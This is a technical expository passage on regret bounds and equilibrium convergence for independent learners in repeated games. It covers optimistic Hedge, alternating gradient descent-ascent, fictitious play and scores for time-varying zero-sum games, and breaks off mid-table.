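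Tsuchiya also proves that optimistic Hedge at rate $1/2$ can't do better. In the hard example, each player has one action that is better than all the others by the same margin, whatever the opponent does, so neither player affects the other's regret. Each player starts from the uniform strategy and loses a little in every round until it has moved to the good action. With the margin set suitably small for the given $T$, these losses add up to almost $\log m / \eta$ for the x-player and $\log n / \eta$ for the y-player. At $\eta = 1/2$, the total is $2(\log m + \log n)$ minus an amount that vanishes as $T$ grows. The leading constant is therefore exact, but only for this algorithm. Always playing the action that has done best so far gives constant regret in this example, although it gives linear regret in others.

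One small piece of shared information does help. If each player knows how many actions the other has, they can set their rates accordingly, and the bound drops to

$$2\sqrt{\log m\,(\log n + \tfrac12)} + 2\sqrt{\log n\,(\log m + \tfrac12)}.$$

This changes almost nothing when each player has ten actions. When the x-player has ten actions and the y-player has a million, it lowers the bound from about 33 to about 24. The learning rates are then about 0.21 for the x-player and about 1.17 for the y-player.

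### What the players had to agree on

In 2011, Constantinos Daskalakis, Alan Deckelbaum and Anthony Kim developed the first independent learners to beat $\sqrt T$ in zero-sum games. In their setting, neither player knows the matrix or how many actions the other has, and each can store only a constant number of payoff vectors. Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013), in *Optimization, Learning, and Games with Predictable Sequences*, report that the average strategies in the 2011 method approach equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$ up to logarithmic factors, and that a player still has Hedge's usual guarantee against an arbitrary opponent. The method adapts one of Yurii Nesterov's optimisation techniques and needs "careful choreography" of the rounds, so the two players, who do not communicate, have to agree on a timetable before the game.

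Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Kim asked whether something as simple as a modified Hedge could do the same. Rakhlin and Sridharan answered with optimistic mirror descent, which covers both Hedge and gradient steps. The player keeps a private strategy $z_t$ and receives some guess $M_t$ of the coming losses. It then computes

$$x_t = \arg\min_{x \in X}\; \eta\langle x, M_t\rangle + D_R(x, z_{t-1}), \qquad z_t = \arg\min_{x \in X}\; \eta\langle x, \ell_t\rangle + D_R(x, z_{t-1}).$$

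The player uses $x_t$ in the game, sees the true losses $\ell_t$, and redoes the step from the same starting point with $\ell_t$ in place of the guess $M_t$. Using Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance measure $D_R$ gives optimistic Hedge, and using half the squared Euclidean distance gives optimistic gradient steps. The regret bound has the same form as before, with $\|\ell_t - M_t\|$ in the middle term, so a guess closer to $\ell_t$ than last round's losses lowers the bound.

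If both players follow the rule with a suitable constant step, their average strategies have a duality gap of order $(\log m + \log n)/T$, and they don't need a timetable. Rakhlin and Sridharan also give a version in which each player computes its step from the changes it has seen in its own losses, capped at $1/11$, and mixes in a tiny amount of the uniform strategy. This worsens the guarantee by a logarithmic factor and requires knowing $T$, but a player no longer has to know whether the opponent is cooperating. Against an arbitrary opponent, the player's regret is of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms. If the opponent runs plain Hedge with the usual small rate, near $1/\sqrt T$, it moves so little from round to round that the optimistic player's regret is still only of order $\log T$. However, the equilibrium guarantee for the averages requires both players' regrets to be small.

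Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, called the three-term bound "regret bounded by variation in utilities". They showed that any $N$ learners whose bounds have this form keep the sum of their regrets constant if the coefficient of the middle term is at most $1/(N-1)^2$ times that of the last. The limit depends on $N$ because a player's payoffs change whenever any of the $N-1$ others moves. For the version of optimistic Hedge above, this allows a learning rate of $1/(2(N-1))$, which for two players is again $1/2$. The players can use different algorithms as long as their constants satisfy the same bound. To protect a player from opponents who use other algorithms, Syrgkanis and colleagues track the total variation in the player's payoffs. Whenever it passes twice the previous limit, the algorithm restarts with a learning rate suited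 to the new limit. This adds a factor of $\log T$ to the regret bound.

They also simulated four bidders competing for four items in repeated auctions, which is not a zero-sum game. Expected bids followed a sawtooth pattern under Hedge but were much steadier under optimistic Hedge. Regrets were also much lower under optimistic Hedge, but the auctions produced about the same total value.

*Adaptive Learning in Continuous Games* (Hsieh, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos, 2021) uses the game $f(x, y) = xy$ to show that shared constants can be a serious requirement. Optimistic gradient steps converge there only if the step is below $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.577$. With both strategies between $-4$ and $8$ and a step of 0.7, the players miss the saddle point at $(0, 0)$, and their regret grows in proportion to $T$. Their average strategies still settle, but on a different, meaningless pair, which makes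 the failure hard for the players to notice.

Their remedy is to let each player set its own step to $1/\lambda_t$, where

$$\lambda_t = \sqrt{\tau + \sum_{s=1}^{t-1} \|g_s - g_{s-1}\|^2},$$

$g_s$ is the gradient that the player saw in round $s$, and $\tau$ is any positive number the player chooses. Against an adversary, the gradients keep changing, $\lambda_t$ grows like $\sqrt t$, and the player has the usual $\sqrt T$ guarantee. Against another learner of the same kind, the changes shrink toward zero, the sum converges, and the step size settles at a value that suits the game without anyone having computed it. Hsieh and colleagues prove that each player's regret then stays below a constant in every convex-concave zero-sum game with smooth payoffs. With suitable distance measures, including those behind gradient steps and Hedge in matrix games, the strategies also converge to a Nash equilibrium,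 though the proof gives no rate. The players need much less prior agreement than they did in 2011. They can use different step sizes and distance measures, and only have to share the general type of rule.

### Constant regret beyond zero-sum games

When the payoffs do not sum to zero, or when there are more than two players, the sum of the regrets can be negative, so a constant bound on the sum does little to limit any one player's regret. Syrgkanis and colleagues proved only an order $T^{1/4}$ bound on individual regret. Chen and Peng lowered this to $T^{1/6}$ for two players running optimistic Hedge, and in 2021 Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich proved a bound of order $\log^4 T$ for any number of players. *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha, 2026) lowered it to $\log T$.

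In 2026, *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar) and *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos) independently removed the dependence on $T$ entirely by using better predictions. Guessing that losses will repeat leaves an error equal to their latest change. Guessing that they will continue along a straight line, $2\ell_{t-1} - \ell_{t-2}$, leaves only the change in that change, which is smaller if everyone moves smoothly. Higher orders continue the pattern. Abbadi and colleagues expand the remaining error and find that the players' own movement controls every term except those that bring in a player who has not appeared yet. With $N$ players, no uncontrolled terms remain after order $N+1$. Simple extrapolation of order $N$ can magnify oscillations by up to $2^N$, so Liu and colleagues build the prediction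 from a chain of moving averages, which keeps the magnification below $e \approx 2.72$, and Abbadi and colleagues discount older errors. Both methods also change the strategy space so that the analysis tracks only positive regret, which prevents one player's negative regret from offsetting another's positive regret. The constants are large. With two players and ten actions each, the bound of Abbadi and colleagues is about 37,000, which $\sqrt{T \log m}$ does not exceed until roughly 600 million rounds.

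Higher-order prediction isn't necessary. Soleymani and Piliouras use only the previous round, but multiply each action's weight by a factor based on the prediction instead of adding the prediction to the running total. Their bound for $N$ players with $d$ actions is $96\sqrt N(2 + \log d)$, about 584 in the same example. (Clairvoyant multiplicative weights had a constant bound in 2022, but only for selected rounds.) Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, then proved that plain optimistic Hedge also has constant regret, without saying how large the constant is. *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* shows that this constant depends on the number of players. Two players with $n$ actions each can keep their regrets to order $n \log n$ in any game. With three players, for every learning rate up to a fixed size, there is a game in which some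 player's regret reaches a level exponential in $n$. In these games, a third player watches the other two repeat a four-round cycle. The last round predicts slow swings in the losses well, but when small swings repeat in fewer than six rounds, the prediction is so far out of phase that it adds to regret. Optimism also fails in some games whose payoffs change periodically.

### Playing the running average

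Low regret doesn't determine how good the strategies are in each round. In the $xy$ example the optimistic players approached equilibrium quickly, but this speed depends on the game. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites proofs that the strategies of optimistic Hedge can converge arbitrarily slowly and that the duality gap of optimistic gradient steps falls like $1/\sqrt t$ in the worst case. Gaps of that size add up to order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, which was the best bound on the total gap in Zhang and colleagues' 2022 list.

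The average strategies do much better, so Cai and colleagues have the players use the averages. Each player runs optimistic Hedge in private, producing strategies $\hat x_1, \hat x_2, \dots$ and $\hat y_1, \hat y_2, \dots$ that it never plays. What it plays in round $t$ is the running average,

$$\bar x_t = \frac1t\sum_{s=1}^t \hat x_s, \qquad \bar y_t = \frac1t\sum_{s=1}^t \hat y_s.$$

The difficulty is that the private algorithm needs to know $A\hat y_t$, the losses against the opponent's private strategy, and the x-player sees only $v_t = A\bar y_t$. But the payoffs are linear, so $t\,v_t$ is the sum of all the private loss vectors up to round $t$, and subtracting the previous sum isolates the newest one:

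$$A\hat y_t = t\,v_t - (t-1)\,v_{t-1}.$$

The y-player does the same. Both private algorithms therefore receive exactly the losses they would have received if the players had used the private strategies openly, and the regret bounds apply to them unchanged. The pair that the players actually use in round $t$ is the average of a low-regret run of length $t$, so with both rates at $1/2$

$$\mathrm{gap}_t \le \frac{2(\log m + \log n) + 1}{t}.$$

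Adding this up bounds the total gap by $(2(\log m + \log n) + 1)(1 + \log T)$. If each player has ten actions, the bound is about 151 after a million rounds. For two plain Hedge players, the total gap can grow in proportion to $T$.

It matters that the bound holds in every round, because a pair that knew $T$ in advance could play anything for $T - 1$ rounds and switch to the average at the end, which would give a good last strategy but a very large total gap. According to Cai and colleagues, an earlier accelerated gradient method already had a gap of order $1/t$ in every round, but its bound grows polynomially with the number of actions, while their own grows logarithmically. Tsuchiya proves that the factor of $\log T$ is unavoidable for this particular method.

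This result limits how much joint computation could help in a fixed game. Meng and Liu's constant bound on the total gap requires a central calculation and players who see the whole payoff function. Independent learners who see only their own losses come within a factor of $\log T$ of that bound. The large losses in stable games come from plain updates, and independence itself seems to add very little to them.

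The method also needs payoffs that are linear in each player's strategy, so it does not cover general convex-concave games, and it needs both players to use it. The recovered vector equals $v_t + (t-1)(v_t - v_{t-1})$, which multiplies any change in the observed losses by $t - 1$. This product stays bounded if the opponent also plays running averages, because its strategy then moves by at most order $1/t$ per round, but it can grow with $t$ if the opponent moves freely. Cai and colleagues suggest that a player track its own regret and switch to a standard algorithm once the regret exceeds order $\log T$, since that cannot happen when the opponent follows the method.

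Noise causes the same problem. When each player sees only one realised payoff per round, Cai and colleagues have the players repeat their $t$-th average for order $t^4$ rounds to estimate the losses accurately enough. The gap is still about $1/t$, but reaching it takes order $t^5$ rounds, so the gap after $k$ rounds is of order $k^{-1/5}$. This is slower than the $k^{-1/4}$ rate that a different method reached in 2026. Changes in the game are amplified too. If the matrix moves from $A_{t-1}$ to $A_t$, the vector that the x-player recovers is off by $(t-1)(A_t - A_{t-1})\bar y_{t-1}$, so a shift of 0.01 in the payoffs at round 1,000 can produce an error of about 10.

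## Taking turns instead of moving at once

In alternating play, only one player changes strategy at a time. The x-player updates against the y-player's current strategy, and the y-player then updates against the x-player's new one:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_X\big(x_t - \eta \nabla_x f(x_t, y_t)\big), \qquad y_{t+1} = \Pi_Y\big(y_t + \eta \nabla_y f(x_{t+1}, y_t)\big).$$

The only change from simultaneous gradient descent-ascent is the subscript $t+1$ in the last gradient. Neither player has to predict anything or see more than its own payoffs, but they have to agree on timing. *Optimism Without Regularization* fits this into ordinary repeated play by letting the y-player change strategy only in even rounds and the x-player only in odd ones, so each strategy lasts two rounds.

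### An ellipse instead of a spiral

On $f(x, y) = xy$, where simultaneous steps spiral outwards, the alternating steps are $x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t$ and $y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1}$ away from the edges. Therefore

$$x_{t+1}^2 - x_t^2 = -\eta y_t (x_{t+1} + x_t), \qquad y_{t+1}^2 - y_t^2 = \eta x_{t+1}(y_{t+1} + y_t).$$

When these are added, the terms in $x_{t+1} y_t$ cancel and $\eta(x_{t+1}y_{t+1} - x_t y_t)$ remains. The quantity

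$$x_t^2 + y_t^2 - \eta\, x_t y_t$$

is therefore the same in every round. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, prove this for any payoff matrix when the strategy sets have no edges.

For $\eta < 2$ the pair stays on an ellipse. With $\eta = 1$ the path is easy to follow by hand. It runs $(0.5, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(0, 0.5)$, $(-0.5, 0)$, $(-0.5, -0.5)$, $(0, -0.5)$ and then repeats. With $\eta = 0.1$ and the same start, the distance from equilibrium stays between about 0.488 and 0.513 for ever, while simultaneous steps take it to 0.82 within 100 rounds. (Bailey and colleagues also allow $\eta = 2$, but there the ellipse opens into two parallel lines and the strategies can drift off along them.)

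The alternating players never get closer to equilibrium, though. For $\eta \le 2$, $(|x|+|y|)^2$ is at least $x^2 + y^2 - \eta xy$, so from $(0.5, 0)$ the duality gap is at least 0.5 in every round and the total gap is at least $T/2$. Optimistic steps kept the total gap below 150 in the same game. The alternating players' average strategies do approach equilibrium, with a duality gap of at most about $15/T$ at $\eta = 0.1$. The sum of the y-player's strategies is $(x_1 - x_{T+1})/\eta$, as with simultaneous steps, but $x_{T+1}$ now stays bounded.

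The two methods behave differently because a simultaneous step multiplies the area of any set of starting points by $1 + \eta^2$, whereas an alternating step leaves it unchanged. Bailey and colleagues point out that alternation is the leapfrog scheme from numerical analysis, one of a family of methods used to calculate planetary orbits because they approximately conserve energy over long periods. They also prove that, under alternation, almost every starting pair returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often.

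### Regret when each move stands for two rounds

The y-player's strategy $y_t$ stays in place while the x-player moves from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$, so the x-player meets it twice. Writing $\ell_t(x) = f(x, y_t)$ for the x-player's loss, alternating regret counts both meetings:

$$\mathrm{Reg}^{\mathrm{alt}}_T = \sum_{t=1}^T \big(\ell_t(x_t) + \ell_t(x_{t+1})\big) - 2 \min_{u \in X} \sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(u).$$

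Hait, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Regret for Online Convex Optimization*, describe alternating regret as ordinary regret plus "cheating regret", so named because the player chooses $x_{t+1}$ after seeing $\ell_t$. If the opponent follows the alternating schedule, there is no cheating, and alternating regret is ordinary regret over all $2T$ rounds. Adding the two players' alternating regrets cancels the payoffs except those at the start and end of play. The duality gap of the average strategies is therefore at most the sum of the alternating regrets divided by $2T$, plus a term of order $1/T$.

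The coin tosses that force ordinary regret of order $\sqrt T$ do not make alternating regret grow. Suppose a player starts with an even split and then always bets on the face that came up last. Each toss counts twice, once for the bet made before the player sees it and once for the bet made after. The player's alternating regret is then at most one penny for any sequence of tosses. Compared with winning every bet, each change of face costs the player two pennies, and each toss of the rarer face costs the best fixed bet four. Each toss of the rarer face causes at most two changes, so the changes cost the player no more than the best fixed bet loses, and the opening even split adds one penny.

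The same rule can have high ordinary regret. If heads and tails strictly alternate, it loses every round after the first, so over an even number of rounds its ordinary regret is $T - 1$ while its alternating regret is $-1$. Low alternating regret therefore does not protect a player against an opponent who ignores the turn order. Copying also fails when the stakes vary. If heads and tails alternate, with heads always worth a penny and tails a tenth of a penny, the copying player roughly breaks even while a constant bet on heads wins 1.8 pennies for every two tosses.

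For gradient steps without edges, alternating regret has an exact formula. If $g_t$ is the gradient of a linear loss, then $\eta g_t = x_t - x_{t+1}$, and the sum collapses to

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \langle g_t,\, x_t + x_{t+1} - 2u\rangle = \frac{\|x_1 - u\|^2 - \|x_{T+1} - u\|^2}{\eta}.$$

So alternating regret against any fixed $u$ is at most $\|x_1 - u\|^2/\eta$, whatever the opponent does and however long the game lasts. This is Bailey and colleagues' main theorem, and they note that it also covers payoffs that change over time. But the bound alone doesn't prevent divergence. In the $xy$ game with unconstrained strategies, a step size above 2 can send both strategies to infinity while the bound still holds.

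### From $T^{1/3}$ to a constant

Once strategies have to be probabilities, the formula picks up an extra term. For Hedge with learning rate $\eta$, Hait and colleagues show that alternating regret against $u$ equals

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\big(D(u\|x_1) - D(u\|x_{T+1})\big) + \frac1\eta \sum_{t=1}^T \big(D(x_t\|x_{t+1}) - D(x_{t+1}\|x_t)\big).$$

Squared Euclidean distance is symmetric, so for gradient steps the last sum disappears. Kullback–Leibler divergence isn't symmetric, but it nearly is for strategies that are close together. The two divergences in each term of the sum are of order $\eta^2$, but they differ by at most $\frac43\eta^3$. With $d$ actions, this gives a bound of $2\log d/\eta + \frac43 \eta^2 T$, or about $3.3\,(\log d)^{2/3}\, T^{1/3}$ with the best choice of $\eta$. For ten actions and a million rounds, that is about 576. Hedge's standard bound on ordinary regret for losses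 between $-1$ and $1$ is $\sqrt{2T \log d}$. Doubled to put it on the same scale, that is about 4,300.

Wibisono, Tao and Piliouras (2022), in *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games*, first showed that when two players both use mirror descent on bounded sets, their average strategies have a duality gap of order $T^{-2/3}$. Cevher, Cutkosky and colleagues (2023), in *Alternation makes the adversary weaker in two-player games*, then showed that the opponent doesn't need to be a learner. Their algorithms keep alternating regret to order $T^{1/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, against any sequence of linear losses, and to order $\log T$ when the player has two actions or chooses from a ball. Hait and colleagues showed that ordinary Hedge also achieves alternating regret of order $T^{1/3}$ against any sequence.

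Hait and colleagues show that Hedge with a fixed learning rate $\eta$ can't guarantee regret below order $T^{1/3}$. In one environment, three actions take turns incurring a loss, and Hedge's regret is of order $\eta^2 T$. In another, a single action always incurs a loss, and Hedge's regret is of order $1/\eta$ while it learns to avoid that action. No choice of $\eta$ keeps both below order $T^{1/3}$. Faster rates for alternating mirror descent have to use the fact that the opponent is also a learner, as *A Symplectic Analysis of Alternating Mirror Descent* (2024) does to reach $T^{1/5}$.

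Two papers from August 2026 independently settled what is possible against an arbitrary opponent. Tao and Zheng (2026), in *Optimal Alternating Regret for Online Learning and Games*, give a modified Hedge whose alternating regret is at most $8 \log d$ for every $T$, or about 18 with ten actions. It exploits the fact that the last loss $c$ is about to count again. The player starts with Hedge-like probabilities $p_i$ and plays

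$$x_i = p_i\Big(1 - \frac{c_i - \theta}{2}\Big), \qquad \theta = \sum_j p_j c_j,$$

which shifts probability towards actions that have just done better than average. The probabilities $p_i$ also include a small penalty on actions whose last loss was far from $\theta$ in either direction. Together the two corrections absorb the errors that accumulate under plain Hedge. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Alternating Regret for the Experts Problem and Online Convex Optimization*, reaches the same rate with explicit formulas for both corrections.

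The factor of $\log d$ is necessary. In Zhang's lower bound, an adversary secretly picks a best action and in each round makes a random half of the remaining candidates lose, always sparing the best one. The player can't tell which half will survive, so each round adds at least one unit of expected alternating regret. With 1,024 actions, this lasts ten rounds, until only the best action remains.

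In a zero-sum matrix game with ten actions per player, Tao and Zheng's bound on the duality gap of the averages is about $21/T$ once the first and last moves are included. The bound for optimistic Hedge was about $10.2/T$, which has the same rate but a smaller constant. Under Tao and Zheng's guarantee, but not the optimistic one, each player's alternating regret stays constant even if the opponent plays arbitrarily, as long as the players still take turns.

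General convex losses are harder to handle because the usual method replaces each loss with its slope at $x_t$, but alternating regret also evaluates the loss at $x_{t+1}$, where the slope may be different. Hait and colleagues instead run Hedge over every point of a $d$-dimensional set and play the weighted average, which gives alternating regret of order $d^{2/3}T^{1/3}$ up to logarithms. Both 2026 papers lower this to order $d \log(1 + T/d)$ and prove that an adversary can force regret of that order on some sets. Regret can grow with $\log T$ even on a two-dimensional disc, so the constant bound for matrix games doesn't extend to all convex-concave games through worst-case bounds on alternating regret.

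It isn't clear what taking turns should mean with more than two players. Hait and colleagues conjecture that extending their results to that case would need a new order of play or a new kind of regret.

### Fictitious play separates alternation from optimism

Alternation and optimism both give more influence to the opponent's latest move. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (2026), a study of the learning method behind strong poker programs, distinguishes the two by how they use this fresh information. Alternation adds it permanently to the player's running total, while optimism uses it as a prediction for one update and then discards it.

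The difference is clearest in fictitious play, where each player puts all its probability on the action with the best total so far. Running-score gradient steps and Hedge both become fictitious play as the learning rate goes to infinity. It has no regularisation, so nothing limits how sharply a strategy responds to the totals. Against an adversary, its regret can grow in proportion to $T$. But when both players use it in a zero-sum game with two actions each, the sum of their regrets is of order at most $\sqrt T$.

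Optimistic fictitious play counts the last round twice. *Optimism Without Regularization* proves that this keeps the sum of regrets below a constant in every two-by-two zero-sum game with a unique, fully mixed equilibrium, however the players break ties. For matching pennies, the proof gives a constant of 72. The optimistic cancellation argument for Hedge needs a finite learning rate, so the proof instead tracks the players' running scores, whose combined size equals the sum of regrets. When the scores are large, the predicted score and the actual next score favour the same actions, so the players switch in time and the combined size stops growing.

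Larger games seem to behave similarly, though nobody has proved it. In simulations of 10,000 rounds from 100 random starts, the average sum of regrets in a 50-action version of rock-paper-scissors was about 243 for plain fictitious play and 2.5 for the optimistic version. In random 50-by-50 games, the averages were 177 and 13, respectively.

Alternating fictitious play doesn't get the same improvement. In matching pennies, if one player starts with an irrational probability between $3/4$ and 1 of showing heads, the sum of alternating regrets is at least of order $\sqrt T$. Near the point where a player should switch faces, its information is slightly out of date, so it switches late and the scores overshoot. The scores then spiral outwards as they did for gradient play at step 1, which gives the same $\sqrt T$ growth.

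In these small games, optimism works without regularisation, but taking turns may do no better than the $\sqrt T$ of plain fictitious play. Alternation does beat $\sqrt T$ with a moderate learning rate, and Tao and Zheng's rule reaches a constant, so this isn't evidence against alternation in general.

The lower bound also depends on how the players keep count. In this version of fictitious play, each player responds to all the payoffs it has received so far. When it updates, it has met the opponent's newest strategy once but nearly all the older ones twice, so the newest counts for half as much. Alternating gradient steps give them all equal weight. If the fictitious players did the same, their scores in matching pennies would go round in a closed loop. Let the x-player's score be the y-player's heads minus tails, let the y-player's score be the x-player's tails minus heads, and let each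 show heads when its own score is positive. Starting from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to avoid ties, the scores run

$$(1.5, -0.5),\ (0.5, -1.5),\ (-0.5, -0.5),\ (-1.5, 0.5),\ (-0.5, 1.5),\ (0.5, 0.5),$$

and repeat. The average strategies then approach fair coins at a rate of $1/T$, with no regularisation and no prediction, although the duality gap is still 2 in every round.

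## Independent learners in games that change

In a fixed game, independent learners who use the same good rule can keep their regrets below a constant and their total gap to order $\log T$. When the game changes, the players' losses are harder to predict and their goal is less clear. An equilibrium of one round may be a poor choice a hundred rounds later, and an equilibrium of the average payoffs may not suit any round. Researchers have proposed several scores for this setting, and play that is perfect under one can fail badly under another.

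### Scores based on the value of the game

Cardoso, Wang and Xu (2018), in *The Online Saddle Point Problem and Online Convex Optimization with Knapsacks*, imagine a planner who chooses both strategies. The planner wants the total payoff to be close to the value of the single game made by adding up all the rounds. Later papers call the resulting score Nash-equilibrium regret. With $\mathrm{val}(f)$ for the value of a game $f$, meaning its payoff at a saddle point, the score is

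$$\Big|\sum_{t=1}^T f_t(x_t, y_t) - \mathrm{val}(f_1 + \dots + f_T)\Big|.$$

Budget constraints motivated this work, as when a retailer with a fixed stock has to set prices without knowing demand. Lagrangian duality turns the stock limit into a second player who sets a price on using the stock. For general convex-concave payoffs, Cardoso and colleagues give an algorithm whose Nash-equilibrium regret is of order $\sqrt{T \log T}$.

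The score can punish perfect play, however. Zhang and colleagues show this with a game in two phases:

$$A_t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ for } t \le T/2, \qquad A_t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ for } t > T/2.$$

Let $a$ and $b$ be the two players' leans towards their first action, again from $-1$ to $1$. The payoff is $ab$ in the first half and $b$ in the second, when the x-player has no influence. At equilibrium, both players choose each action with equal probability in the first half, for a value of 0, and the y-player always picks the first column in the second half, for a value of 1. Playing the equilibrium in every round therefore gives a total payoff of $T/2$. But the summed game has payoff $\frac{T}{2}\,b(a+1)$, and its value is 0 because the x-player can make the payoff zero by choosing $a = -1$. Equilibrium play in every round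 thus has a Nash-equilibrium regret of $T/2$, or 5,000 after 10,000 rounds.

Cardoso and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always keep Nash-equilibrium regret and both players' ordinary regrets growing more slowly than $T$. A small change to the two-phase game shows why. Suppose the payoff in the second half is either $b$ or $-b$, and nothing in the first half reveals which. The summed game has value 0 in both cases. Let $S$ be the sum of the x-player's leans over the first half. The y-player could have won $S + T/2$ by always playing $b = 1$ if the second half pays $b$, or $-S + T/2$ by always playing $b = -1$ if it pays $-b$. At least one of these totals is $T/2$ or more. If the pair has small Nash-equilibrium regret, the y-player wins only about 0 in either case, so in at least one of them its regret is about $T/2$ or more.

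This conflict was a problem for the original application, because the reduction from budgets needs both kinds of regret to be small. Cardoso and colleagues therefore assume in that part of their paper that rewards and costs are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Curvature doesn't remove the conflict either, since *Online Min-Max Optimization*, by Vyas and Bullins, extends the impossibility result to payoffs that are strongly convex in $x$ and strongly concave in $y$.

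Zhang and colleagues repair the two-phase example by taking the value of each round separately. Their dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret is

$$\Big|\sum_{t=1}^T \big(f_t(x_t, y_t) - \mathrm{val}(f_t)\big)\Big|.$$

Perfect play now scores zero, and the score never exceeds the total gap. An algorithm can keep this score and both players' regrets low at the same time.

Meng and Liu object that errors can cancel inside the absolute value. If the payoff is far above the equilibrium value in half the rounds and equally far below it in the other half, the score is zero. This happens in the four-round cycle in matching pennies, where the duality gap is 2 in every round. Meng and Liu also observed the effect in a simulated game whose saddle point jumped between three branches. The average score went to zero for every algorithm they tried, but only one approached the saddle points.

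Taking the absolute value separately in each round wouldn't be enough. *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the payoff $((x-1)^2 + 5)(5 - y^2)$, with both strategies between $-2$ and $2$. The saddle point is $(1, 0)$, with value 25. The pair $(2, \sqrt{5/6})$ also gives 25, because the y-player's mistake cancels the increase caused by the x-player's mistake. Players could repeat this pair forever and score zero in every round, despite a duality gap of about 9.2. So dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret measures how close the total payoff is to the total of the saddle-point values, but not how well either player played.

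Vyas and Bullins want the players to find one good compromise for the whole sequence. They take the saddle point $(x', y')$ of the summed payoffs and score the pair by

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big(f_t(x_t, y') - f_t(x', y_t)\big).$$

One of their examples is an investor who wants a fixed mix of stocks that does well against a fixed manipulation of the prices. They prove that, for strongly convex-strongly concave payoffs, plain gradient steps whose size shrinks like $1/t$ keep this score to order $\log T$. The average strategies then approach $(x', y')$, with squared distance of order $(\log T)/T$.

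Low dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret doesn't guarantee that the average strategies approach $(x', y')$. In one counterexample, the environment places each round's saddle point one unit away from the x-player in even rounds and one unit away from the y-player in odd rounds. The payoff is alternately 1 above and 1 below the saddle-point value, so this regret never exceeds 1, yet the average strategies can stay a constant distance from $(x', y')$. The new score also needs curvature to guarantee convergence, because in ordinary matching pennies, where $x'$ and $y'$ are fair coins, every sequence of play scores zero.

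A compromise is the wrong aim for players who need to be right now. Liu, Yan and colleagues consider a game whose saddle point moves from $x = 1$ to $x = -1$ halfway through. If both players choose the strategy that would have been best over all past rounds, their regrets are at most of order $\log T$. But at the end of the game the x-player has only reached 0, although the saddle point has been at $-1$ for half the game. Their own score compares the players with each round's saddle point $(x_t^*, y_t^*)$ and gives old rounds exponentially less weight:

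$$\sum_{t=1}^T \rho^{\,T-t}\big(f_t(x_t, y_t^*) - f_t(x_t^*, y_t)\big), \qquad 0 < \rho < 1.$$

If this goes to zero, so does the error in the latest round. Like the score of Vyas and Bullins, it relies on curvature.

### Many learners inside each player

Zhang and colleagues designed one algorithm to do well on regret, dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret and the total gap together. Each player runs it separately and sees only its own losses. The starting point is the three-term regret bound for optimistic updates, extended to a moving comparison sequence. With step size $\eta$ and constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, the x-player's dynamic regret against $u_1, \dots, u_T$ is at most

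$$\frac{\alpha}{\eta}\big(1 + P^u_T\big) + \eta\beta\, E_T - \frac{\gamma}{\eta}\, S_T,$$

where $P^u_T$ is the path length of the comparison sequence. As before, $E_T$ and $S_T$ add up the squared changes in the player's losses and in its strategies. When the matrix changes, the x-player's losses $\ell_t = A_t y_t$ change for two reasons:

$$\ell_t - \ell_{t-1} = (A_t - A_{t-1})\,y_t + A_{t-1}(y_t - y_{t-1}).$$

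The opponent's credit for its own movement can still cancel the second term, as in a fixed game. The first term remains because neither player controls it. The players need a large step size when the comparison path is long and a small one when changes in the matrix are large, but they don't know in advance which they will face.

Each player therefore runs several base learners that use the same optimistic rule, with step sizes that double from one learner to the next. The smallest step is of order $1/\sqrt T$, and each player needs ten learners for a million rounds. A combining layer gives learner $i$ a weight $p_{t,i}$ and plays the weighted average $x_t = \sum_i p_{t,i}\, x_{t,i}$. It adjusts the weights with optimistic gradient steps, based on how well each learner's strategy would have done.

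The cancellation no longer works automatically, because the opponent reacts to the movement of the combined strategy, while each base learner's credit is for its own movement. The combined strategy can also move when the weights change:

$$x_t - x_{t-1} = \sum_i p_{t,i}\,(x_{t,i} - x_{t-1,i}) + \sum_i (p_{t,i} - p_{t-1,i})\,x_{t-1,i}.$$

Zhang and colleagues deal with the first sum by adding a correction of $\lambda\|x_{t,i} - x_{t-1,i}\|_1^2$ to learner $i$'s loss in the combining layer. This shifts weight towards learners that move less and gives the player a new credit that cancels the sum. The correction also slightly raises the best learner's loss in the combining layer, but that learner's own credit offsets the increase. The combining layer's optimistic steps supply a credit for changes in the weights.

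The algorithm also includes one dummy learner for each action, which always plays that action. The dummies help only with the total gap. In a matrix game, there is always a best response that is a single action, so the combining layer can move weight directly to that action's dummy even if no base learner has learned to play it yet.

The bounds use three measures of change. $P^*_T$ is the total distance that the equilibrium moves, choosing the equilibria that move least if a round has several. The other two measure changes in the matrices themselves, with $\bar A$ as their average:

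$$V_T = \sum_{t=2}^T \|A_t - A_{t-1}\|_\infty^2, \qquad W_T = \sum_{t=1}^T \|A_t - \bar A\|_\infty.$$

Zhang and colleagues prove the following bounds for when both players use the algorithm. The bounds omit logarithms of $T$ and factors that depend on the number of actions, and they use $Q_T = V_T + \min\{P^*_T, W_T\}$.

| Score | Changing game | Fixed game |
|---|---|---|
| Each player's regret | $\sqrt{1 + Q_T}$ | constant |
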